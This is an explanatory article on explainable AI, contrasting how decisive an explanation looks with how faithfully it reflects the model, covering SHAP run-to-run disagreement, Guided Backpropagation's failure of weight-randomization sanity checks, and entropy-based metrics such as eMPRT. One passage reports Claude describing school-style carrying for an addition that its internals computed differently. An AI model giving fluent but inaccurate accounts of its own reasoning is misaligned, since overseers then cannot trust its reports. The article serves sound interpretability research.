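# Decisive-Looking Explanations of AI Models: Confidence versus Faithfulness

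## What makes an explanation look decisive, and what makes it faithful

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of what some part of the model does. People need such explanations because a neural network computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can find the reason for an output by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, therefore build methods that produce something a person can understand, such as a picture, a ranking or a sentence. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that institutions in lending, healthcare and public services treat explanations as authoritative, and use them to justify decisions to the people affected and to show regulators that they comply with the rules.

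An explanation can look more certain than the evidence justifies. Saliency maps, feature labels and self-explanations all raise this problem in different ways.

A saliency map explains a decision about an image by scoring how much each pixel mattered to it and drawing the scores over the image. If a phone app identifies the bird in a photograph as a kingfisher, the map might show the beak in red and leave the branch and sky dark. Such a list of scores is called an attribution. Attributions can also explain other kinds of decisions, such as one about a loan application, where the scores would be for income, savings or the length of the loan.

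A feature label describes a part of the model rather than one decision. Some internal units activate strongly on certain inputs and hardly at all on others. To label a unit, a researcher or another model looks over the inputs that activate it and briefly describes what they have in common. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, found a feature in its Sonnet model, labeled "Golden Gate Bridge", that activates on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and on pictures of it.

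A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. When a user asks Claude how it worked out that 36 plus 59 is 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares that account with what the company's researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path determines the last digit, and the two combine to give the answer. Claude's explanation is fluent and arithmetically sound, but it describes a different procedure. Anthropic cautions that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what they show may be an artifact. The researchers' account is therefore also partial, but unlike Claude's, it is based on measurements of the model's internals.

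### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two terms from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describe what went wrong in the addition case. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. For instance, "fidelity" often means faithfulness.

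It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one in which a classifier makes the decision and a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies the reasons. The generator learns to write reasons that sound good, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did. They ask us to imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge would be acting on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

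*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. If the bird app calls every bird near water a kingfisher, a map that highlights the riverbank is faithful, but it will look like a poor explanation because it accurately shows the bad reason behind the app's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies and therefore loses information, so on some inputs it will not match what the model did. They think a strictly faithful explanation will likely never be found, and that researchers should instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This seems right. If so, one counterexample to a decisive-looking explanation shows only that it is imperfect, as we should expect, and doesn't settle whether it is good enough to use.

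### Concentration, specificity and stated confidence

"Decisive-looking" covers three properties that have little to do with one another.

Concentration is how far an attribution puts its weight on a few input features. The map with the glowing beak is highly concentrated. Specificity is how narrow a class of inputs or causes a verbal explanation names. "Golden Gate Bridge" is more specific than "bridges", which is more specific than "places". Stated confidence is the certainty stated in an explanation or by its author, in words or as a number, as in "the model definitely relied on the beak" or "90% sure".

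An explanation can be concentrated, specific or confidently stated without being all three. For example, "Possibly a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in fog" is very specific but hesitant, while "This unit certainly has something to do with places" is confident but vague. Each property can also mislead in its own way. A concentrated map misleads if the model used features that the map leaves dark. A specific label misleads if the unit also responds to things outside the label. Stated confidence misleads if the speaker is wrong more often than the stated number implies.

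### Three quantities that readers confuse

Concentration is also easy to mistake for something else. Three quantities sit close together whenever a model makes a prediction and a method explains it:

- the model's confidence in its answer, such as a probability of 0.97 that the bird is a kingfisher;
- the spread of importance over the input features, which is a claim about how the model works;
- the explainer's uncertainty about which features mattered, which is a fact about how well the method has pinned down its own scores.

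How widely a map spreads its weight does not show how certain the result is. A map can spread its weight over five pixels even when the method leaves no doubt that all five mattered, and a map with a single bright pixel can come from a method that would highlight a different pixel on another run.

Hwang and colleagues give an example of this second kind. A model trained on German credit records denies a loan with high confidence to an applicant they call Alice. They explain the denial with SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. One run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application ranks three different features highest: savings status, checking account status and credit history.

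The rankings differ between runs because SHAP relies on sampling. An exact Shapley value requires 2^(d−1) subsets for each of d features, or 32,768 subsets per feature for the 16 features in the German data, so SHAP approximates. It also fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a limited sample of other applicants, and a new sample can change the ranking. The model's confidence in the denial stays the same between runs, and someone who saw only one of the lists would not notice a problem. Hwang and colleagues found such disagreement across several datasets and types of model, including on high-confidence predictions.

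The explainer's uncertainty can also shrink while the model stays the same. In an example from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), the error ranges around the feature scores overlap when the method draws 100 samples but not when it draws 2,000. Some methods report all the quantities together. Calibrated Explanations, which *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) sets out to speed up, gives the model's probability and a weight for each feature, each with its own interval. A reader could see a narrow interval around the probability and wide ones around the weights, or the reverse.

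Low uncertainty in the explainer doesn't prove that its explanations are faithful, because a method that returns the same wrong map every time has no variation between runs.

### Entropy and a four-feature example

Of the three forms of apparent certainty, concentration is the easiest to put a number on. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, do it with entropy, a measure of spread. Take an attribution with scores a₁ to a_d for d features. Drop the signs and divide each score by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

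$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|}$$

The entropy of the attribution is then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

where a feature with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when all the weight is on one feature, and reaches its maximum, ln d, when every feature has the same weight.

Suppose a model has four input features whose true contributions to one prediction are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares these with three maps an explainer might produce. The last column adds up how far each map's weights are from the true ones.

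| Map | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.4 |
| All weight on one feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| True weights in reverse order | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.8 |

The map that puts all its weight on one feature looks the most decisive but is the least faithful to this model. It identifies the most important feature but gives no weight to the other three, which together account for 0.6 of the total. The equal-weight map looks indecisive and loses the ranking, yet its weights are much closer to the true ones.

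A more basic limitation is that entropy cannot distinguish the reversed map from the true one. Entropy depends on the sizes of the weights, not on which feature each one belongs to, so the two maps have exactly the same entropy. A low value is not always a bad sign, either. If the model had relied on only one feature, the correct entropy would have been 0, and any spread would have been an error. Judging faithfulness from entropy therefore requires knowing something about the model.

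Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness separately from what they call complexity. They measure complexity with entropy, on the grounds that people cannot process much information at once, and they observe that an explanation with equal weights counts as complex even if it is faithful. Subhash and colleagues also treat complexity as the effort needed to understand an explanation, and note that it is often in tension with faithfulness.

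Another example from Bhatt and colleagues shows how a single map can mix up spread and uncertainty. Two explainers assign weights to the same two-feature input. One puts all the weight on the first feature and the other puts it all on the second, so each map has an entropy of 0. Their average splits the weight evenly and has the maximum possible entropy, ln 2. Someone who sees only the averaged map cannot tell whether the model used both features or the explainers disagreed about which one it used.

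### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

The four-feature example stipulated the true contributions, which nobody has in practice. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explainers on one neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that works from the gradients of the model's output, both gave glucose an important positive role. But the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP and for it under Integrated Gradients. Without ground truth, there is no way to settle which method is right about the network.

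Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not solve the problem either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons, choosing random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

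The natural alternative is to remove a feature from the input and see how much the output changes. But something has to take the feature's place. A photograph of a bird with a grey box over its wing is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change because of the box. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this by building artificial data in which removal leaves no trace. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures that Hesse and colleagues assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. One deletes the wings, runs the model again, and takes the drop in its output as the wings' true importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish this ground truth about the model from ground truth about the data. If the model relies on an irrelevant part, a faithful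 explanation should point to that part.

Even this method can miss parts that matter. If the beak or the wings alone would be enough for the model, deleting just one doesn't change its output, so both get an importance of zero. It is also unclear how far results on artificial birds apply to photographs.

So researchers rely on indirect measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, with no consensus among them. The underlying reason, according to Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every faithfulness metric is a proxy with its own assumptions. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), Sun and four co-authors tuned language models to score better on one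 such metric for their written step-by-step reasoning. The gains did not consistently carry over to other metrics, so at least some of these metrics measure different things.

### Two audiences for a decisive explanation

When there is no ground truth to check an explanation against, people may judge its accuracy by how it looks, and metrics may score it the same way.

Some of the evidence about people concerns persuasion in general. In the user study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI suggestion, and could then switch. Among participants with no prior experience of AI who saw text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and they had been wrong. They switched almost as often, 73.3% of the time, when the AI was wrong and they had been right. Participants with AI experience discriminated better, at 51.1% against 36.9%.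 These figures compare correct and incorrect answers, not faithful and unfaithful explanations, and they do not separate decisiveness from everything else that makes a text persuasive.

A metric can make the same mistake as a person. A benchmark that awards points for low entropy would rank the one-feature map in the table higher than the true one. Stated confidence can be tested for calibration, that is, whether statements made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but testing an explanation's confidence this way requires first determining whether the explanation is right.

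## Guided Backpropagation: sharp maps that survive randomizing the model

Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation, a method for drawing saliency maps, in 2014. Its maps are crisp. Given a photograph of a bird, it typically traces the outline of the head and wings and leaves much of the background blank. Four years later, researchers erased what a network had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, and the maps hardly changed. This is probably the best-known case of a decisive-looking explanation failing a test of faithfulness, although researchers still disagree about how much the failure proves.

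### From a class score back to the pixels

An image classifier passes a photograph through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights and adds the results. It then applies a rule called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with 0. The last layer produces one score per class, such as "kingfisher" or "heron".

A plain gradient map shows how much a slight change in each pixel would affect one of those scores. Making one takes four steps:

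1. Run the photograph through the network and record which units have an output above 0.
2. Pick the score to explain, usually the highest.
3. Work backward from that score one layer at a time, calculating how much the score would rise if each unit's output rose a little. This number is the gradient, and it is negative for a unit that counts against the class. If a unit's output was 0, nothing passes through it to the layers below.
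4. Draw the numbers that arrive at the pixels.

Guided Backpropagation adds one rule to step 3: set every negative gradient to 0 before moving down to the next layer. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a formula for each ReLU unit that amounts to

$$T = \mathbf{1}[y > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\cdot R$$

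where y is the sum that entered the unit on the way up, R is the gradient that reaches it on the way back down, and T is what it passes on. Each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without the condition R > 0, the formula gives the plain gradient.

Plain gradient maps are speckled and hard to read. The extra rule makes Guided Backpropagation maps much sharper, with many more pixels at exactly 0. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this is because a pixel appears only if it provides positive evidence all the way up the network. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also credits the removal of negative gradients for the sharper picture. But the network's score also depends on evidence against the class, so the rule discards part of what the network computed.

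### Why the map resembles the photograph

A two-pixel image is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose both pixels have a brightness of 1 and four hidden units respond to the image, with weights (3, 1), (−1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, −1). The kingfisher score adds the outputs of the first two units and subtracts the outputs of the last two. The heron score does the opposite.

| Score to explain | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
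|---|---|---|
| Kingfisher | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Heron | (1, −1) | (3, 2) |

The plain gradients for the two classes are exact opposites because whatever raises one score lowers the other. The Guided Backpropagation maps for the two classes, however, are nearly the same, and both are close to the image. Their cosine similarity to the image, (1, 1), is 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. A unit responds only if its weights point roughly toward the image. Guided Backpropagation adds up some of those weights without subtracting any, so the total also points roughly toward the image, whichever units contributed.

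Nie and colleagues prove a general version of this for a small convolutional network with random weights, in which each filter covers one small patch of the image at a time. With enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map approximates the input image, whatever class it is supposed to explain, while the plain gradient map approximates random noise. Small patches keep the required number of filters modest. For patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors, at most about a thousand filters are needed in theory to keep the estimation error below 0.1. The effect largely disappears without small patches. When Nie and colleagues connected every hidden unit to every pixel, even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

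Training changes the map without tying it to the class. Learned filters respond to some kinds of patch and ignore others. Many filters in the first layer detect edges, so patches of plain sky or water drop out and the rest looks like a careful outline drawing. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient map changed a great deal but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They conclude that the method partially recovers the image and is in principle unrelated to the network's decision. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about many other methods that modify the backward calculation.

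### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this suspicion into two tests that can apply to any explanation method. They call the tests sanity checks, meaning that a usable method should pass them, but passing does not prove that the method is good.

The model randomization test replaces learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. A method that explains what the network has learned should give a very different map once those weights are replaced. In the cascading version, the researchers randomized the layer nearest the output, then the next one down as well, and so on until no learned weights were left. For Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact.

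In the data randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, the network does no better than guessing. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same, they argue, it did not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

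To measure how similar two maps were, they used:

- Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, calculated both with the signs of the scores and without them;
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch;
- HOG, or histograms of gradients, which they used to summarize the visual structure of each map before correlating the summaries.

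Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer into a coarse patch of color over the image. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel to make it sharper. Adebayo and colleagues report that neither method's map changed in the cascading test, however much of the network they randomized. This slightly overstates the result, because Nie and colleagues' pictures show that Guided Backpropagation restores every fine detail of the photograph when all the weights are random but drops much of the background when they are trained. The outline of the object, which a person would take for an explanation, survives in both cases.

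The result was less extreme for the network trained on shuffled labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten 0 the method still gave positive scores to most of the digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training data and no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, most of all those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. People expect the evidence for "bird" to lie along the bird's edges, so someone who sees those edges highlighted may take this as confirmation that the network is working properly.

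Looking like the output of an edge detector is not enough reason to reject a map. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can also look like edge drawings. On 100 ImageNet photographs, randomizing all the weights reduced the correlation between the original and new maps to 0.278, and the selected regions hardly overlapped. The outlines therefore depended heavily on the learned weights, which nobody could have known just by looking at them.

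The model randomization test has since become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails sanity checks.

### When the eye and the ranking disagree

Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. After several stages of randomization, people could still make out the bird in its maps, and the maps were still similar to the originals as measured by SSIM, HOG and rank correlation without signs. However, the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The same pixels still stood out, but their signs, which show whether they count for or against the class, no longer matched those in the original maps.

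Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. On a handwritten digit with a black background, that difference is 0 everywhere except on the digit, so this multiplication gives the map the shape of the digit whatever the model's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied an image by random numbers.

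Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the multiplication contributes. Without it, the SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost half as large, and the maps looked random from the third stage on. When they tested BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as positive or negative, Integrated Gradients changed under randomization with or without the multiplication. A word enters the model as a long list of numbers with no visual structure, and adding up the scores along that list lets positive and negative values cancel.

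So the same method can pass the test on text and appear to fail it on photographs. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients also did fairly well on a weather forecasting model, in a test that included comparing each map with the input. That comparison is useful because it directly shows how much of each map is copied from the input. This is no defense of Guided Backpropagation, which does not multiply by the input and, according to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, fails for different reasons.

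### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that two maps can be similar because both are correct. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of an untrained network may do so too. ImageNet photographs, with one object near the center, could have the same problem. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both the trained model and the images on which researchers compare the maps.

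They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map of an untrained network. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, such as a rectangle. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify which shape, if any, had been added, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, each image paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of five classes, in this case the espresso. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. For the network trained on the pairs, the two methods highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, whereas for an untrained network they highlighted both photographs.

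This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model. The results also fit Nie and colleagues' account if training on the pairs made the convolutional layers filter out baboons, though Yona and Greenfeld did not set out to test that. Their evidence is mostly example pictures, and the tasks are deliberately artificial. The original finding still matters for an ordinary photograph of one bird. If an untrained network would have produced nearly the same outline, the user cannot tell from the outline whether the trained network learned anything about kingfishers.

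Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model. They worry that the sanity check, when done carefully, is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since almost every method may pass.

### Noise and the order of the layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, direct their criticism at the measurements. For corresponding patches A and B of two maps, SSIM multiplies a term that compares their average values by this fraction:

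$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where cov is the covariance between the patches, var is the variance within each patch, and c is a constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so the fraction is small. A method that ignored the model and printed fresh noise each time would get an excellent score, because its maps would never resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. Some of the plain gradient's success may therefore have nothing to do with faithfulness.

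The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In Adebayo and colleagues' own data on Inception v3, Grad-CAM ranked near the top for similarity by SSIM, together with the two methods that failed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports another example, from a model that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which looks like a failure. But the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of which patches they highlight.

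Binder and colleagues also object to the order of randomization. Starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact, and these still determine which parts of the image produce strong signals. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake affect the output. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if two equally large groups of units feed a randomly weighted unit, and one group's outputs are at least ten times as large as the other's, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, so randomizing that layer leaves much of the output as it was. A faithful map of a partly randomized network should therefore keep some of its structure.

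The order of randomization affects the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in several orders on one method. Randomizing only the fourth layer left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map, but the correlation at that layer was 0.02 in the top-down cascade and −0.18 in the bottom-up one.

This objection explains the early stages of a cascade better than the end. In the last stage of Adebayo and colleagues' test, no learned layers remained, but the map still showed the outline of the bird. Nie and colleagues' theorem covers that case and implies that the outline comes from the method.

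### Doing well when pixels disappear

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation does well on a different test, which blurs the regions each map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, blurring the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation lowered confidence substantially more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, likewise found that Guided Backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients at locating the labeled object, by 0.632 to 0.554 on one measure, though they had chosen the layer at which to apply it.

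Covering the regions these maps highlight greatly reduces the network's performance, even though the maps have little to do with its decision. To explain this, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends Nie and colleagues' theory to several related methods and argues that a pixel scores highly when it feeds many active units. Covering such pixels disrupts the network whichever class it was going to choose, so good results on a blurring test do not show that a map gives the reasons for a particular answer.

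Zheng and colleagues dispute part of Binder and colleagues' explanation. They built maps from only the weakest 10% of active units and found that, in the higher layers, these matched maps built from the strongest 10%, so the maps' stability does not come from strong signals. They also showed that the maps do depend on the weights. Setting most of the top layers' weights to 0, instead of replacing them with random numbers, removed much of the picture. The photograph reappears when the weights point in all directions, as random weights do.

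In their view, these maps show which information from the image reaches the decision, and it is a mistake to read them as importance scores. This defense is reasonable, but it means the maps don't provide what most users want from a saliency map. An outline of the bird would show that the network retained the bird's edges, but not whether those edges made "kingfisher" more likely than "heron".

A method also loses some information when it reduces its calculation to a map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares entire backward calculations, treating each as a distribution over paths through the network. The distance between these distributions separates trained networks from randomized ones even when the final maps look alike.

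Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the randomization test only to check whether an explanation method responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that do. That seems right, given how noise affects the similarity scores.

### Measuring a rise in entropy

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT) in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (sMPRT), still compares maps but first reduces their noise by averaging the maps from several copies of the image, typically 50, each with small random changes. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while Guided Backpropagation's result barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise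 therefore accounts for part of the original difference, but much of it remains.

Efficient MPRT, or eMPRT, does away with the comparison. The reasoning is that a fully random network has nothing informative to explain, so its map should be closer to noise. The score is the relative rise in the map's entropy:

$$\text{eMPRT} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here e is the map of the trained network, ê is the map of the fully randomized one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram. To calculate ξ, sort the pixel scores into B bins by value and count the number of pixels cᵢ in each bin:

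$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} c_j}$$

A positive result means that entropy rose after randomization, and 0 means that it stayed the same.

Histogram entropy measures how varied a map's scores are, while the entropy Bhatt and colleagues use measures how widely a map spreads its weight. A map with four equal weights has the highest possible entropy on their measure but a histogram entropy of 0, because all four scores fall into one bin. A map with all its weight on one of the four features has a histogram entropy of 0.56. For large images, a mostly blank map has low histogram entropy because most of its pixels share a bin.

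Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was best on all four. None of the maps reached the entropy of pure noise, even with every weight randomized. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, reversing the 2018 result. The control, a map of random scores, should have ranked last. It ranked lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still. The maps from all ten methods changed somewhat under randomization, so all ten passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

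Researchers compared the reliability of eMPRT and the original test by checking whether each test's scores stayed stable under small disturbances and responded to large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, eMPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74. It beat the original test in 12 of 16 settings, often by small margins.

### Why eMPRT favors maps that start out sharp

Dividing by the starting entropy favors methods whose maps start with low entropy, which are often the blanker and sharper maps. Suppose randomization raises the entropy of one method's maps from 2 to 3 and another's from 4 to 5. Both rise by 1, but the first method scores 0.50 and the second scores 0.25.

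The score also has a ceiling, because histogram entropy cannot exceed ln B, which is about 5.3 for 200 bins. A map that starts with an entropy of 2 could score as much as 1.65, but one that starts at 4 could score at most 0.32, even if randomization turned it into perfect noise. Hedström and colleagues defend the division by saying that it makes scores more comparable across methods. That would be true if starting entropy were only a matter of scale, but it partly reflects how decisive the map looks.

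This probably helps Guided Backpropagation. On a trained network, its maps leave large areas blank, so their entropy starts low. On a random network, according to Nie and colleagues, it restores the photograph in full detail, with a much wider range of values. The entropy rises and the method scores well, even though the second map is a recognizable picture of the bird. A plain gradient map is speckled both before and after randomization, so its entropy has little room to rise. eMPRT never compares the two maps, so it cannot detect that the same outline appears in both. It can also give a low score to a method that depends heavily on the weights. If randomization moved a method's map from the beak to the tail but kept the same mix of values, the method would score 0.

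*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared histogram entropy with a separate measure of noise, using six methods on six trained networks. Of the existing methods, SmoothGrad produced maps with the highest histogram entropy, yet on every network its maps were less noisy than those of Integrated Gradients. If higher entropy does not reliably mean more noise, a rise in entropy is weak evidence that an explanation has lost information.

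Researchers already use the score to choose between methods. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers, uses eMPRT as one of its two randomization metrics. Reporting the entropy before and after randomization, alongside the ratio, would let readers check whether a high score came from a large change in entropy or a low starting value.

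## Entropy and sparseness scores: benchmarks that reward concentrated maps

eMPRT favors sharp maps by accident, because it divides by the starting entropy. Other scores favor them on purpose. Benchmarks that compare many explanation methods on the same models often include a complexity or sparseness score, which improves as a map puts more of its weight on fewer features. The aim is to measure how easy a map is to read. This becomes a problem when a good mark for readability can make up for being wrong about the model.

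### How low entropy became a goal

Bhatt and colleagues want an attribution to be faithful, to change little when the input changes little, and to have low entropy. The third goal is meant to help the reader and is not based on any claim about models. User studies would be needed to test whether people do better with low-entropy maps.

Bhatt and colleagues also designed two procedures that merge the maps of several explainers into one whose entropy is no higher than that of any input map. This can hide disagreement between the explainers. In their example, two explainers each put all the weight on a different feature. Both maps have an entropy of 0, so the merged map must also put all its weight on a single feature. This makes it look certain, whereas the plain average shows the disagreement by splitting the weight between the two features.

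Another common score uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequal incomes are. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, credit this score, called Sparseness, to a 2020 paper by Chalasani and colleagues. To calculate it, turn the scores into weights as for entropy and sort them from smallest to largest, so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest of d weights. Then

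$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}$$

The index is 0 when all weights are equal and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/d, when one feature has all the weight. For the four-feature example, whose true contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is

$$0.1\cdot\tfrac{3.5}{4} + 0.2\cdot\tfrac{2.5}{4} + 0.3\cdot\tfrac{1.5}{4} + 0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{4} = 0.375$$

and the index is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The map with all its weight on one feature scores 0.75, the most that any map of four features can score.

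Neither formula involves the model. Suppose a map put all its weight on the least important feature, whose true contribution is 0.1. Its total error would be 1.8 out of a possible 2, but it would still get the best possible score for both entropy and sparseness. Of the 41 groups of metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, 13 evaluate the explanation without running the model.

### Deletion and insertion scores

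A benchmark normally includes faithfulness scores too, and these should catch a map that points to the wrong feature. Two widely used ones are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, explain how deletion works:

1. Sort the regions of the image from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
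2. Black out the highest-scoring region, run the model again, and record its score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Black out the next region as well, and continue until the whole image is black.
4. Divide the recorded scores by the largest of them, plot them against the fraction of the image that is black, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the model's score fell quickly once the supposedly important regions were gone. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is good.

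The saliency scores affect the result only by setting the order in which regions are removed. In the four-feature example, suppose the model outputs 1 when all the features are present, and removing a feature lowers the output by that feature's true contribution. Removing the features in the correct order then gives outputs of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and an area of 0.375.

Squaring each weight and dividing by the new total gives weights of 0.533, 0.3, 0.133 and 0.033. This map exaggerates the top feature and understates the bottom two, but the order is the same, so the deletion score is still 0.375 and the insertion score doesn't change either. But entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.08, and the Gini index rises from 0.25 to 0.42. On these measures, the map has become easier to read and no less faithful, although its weights are now wrong.

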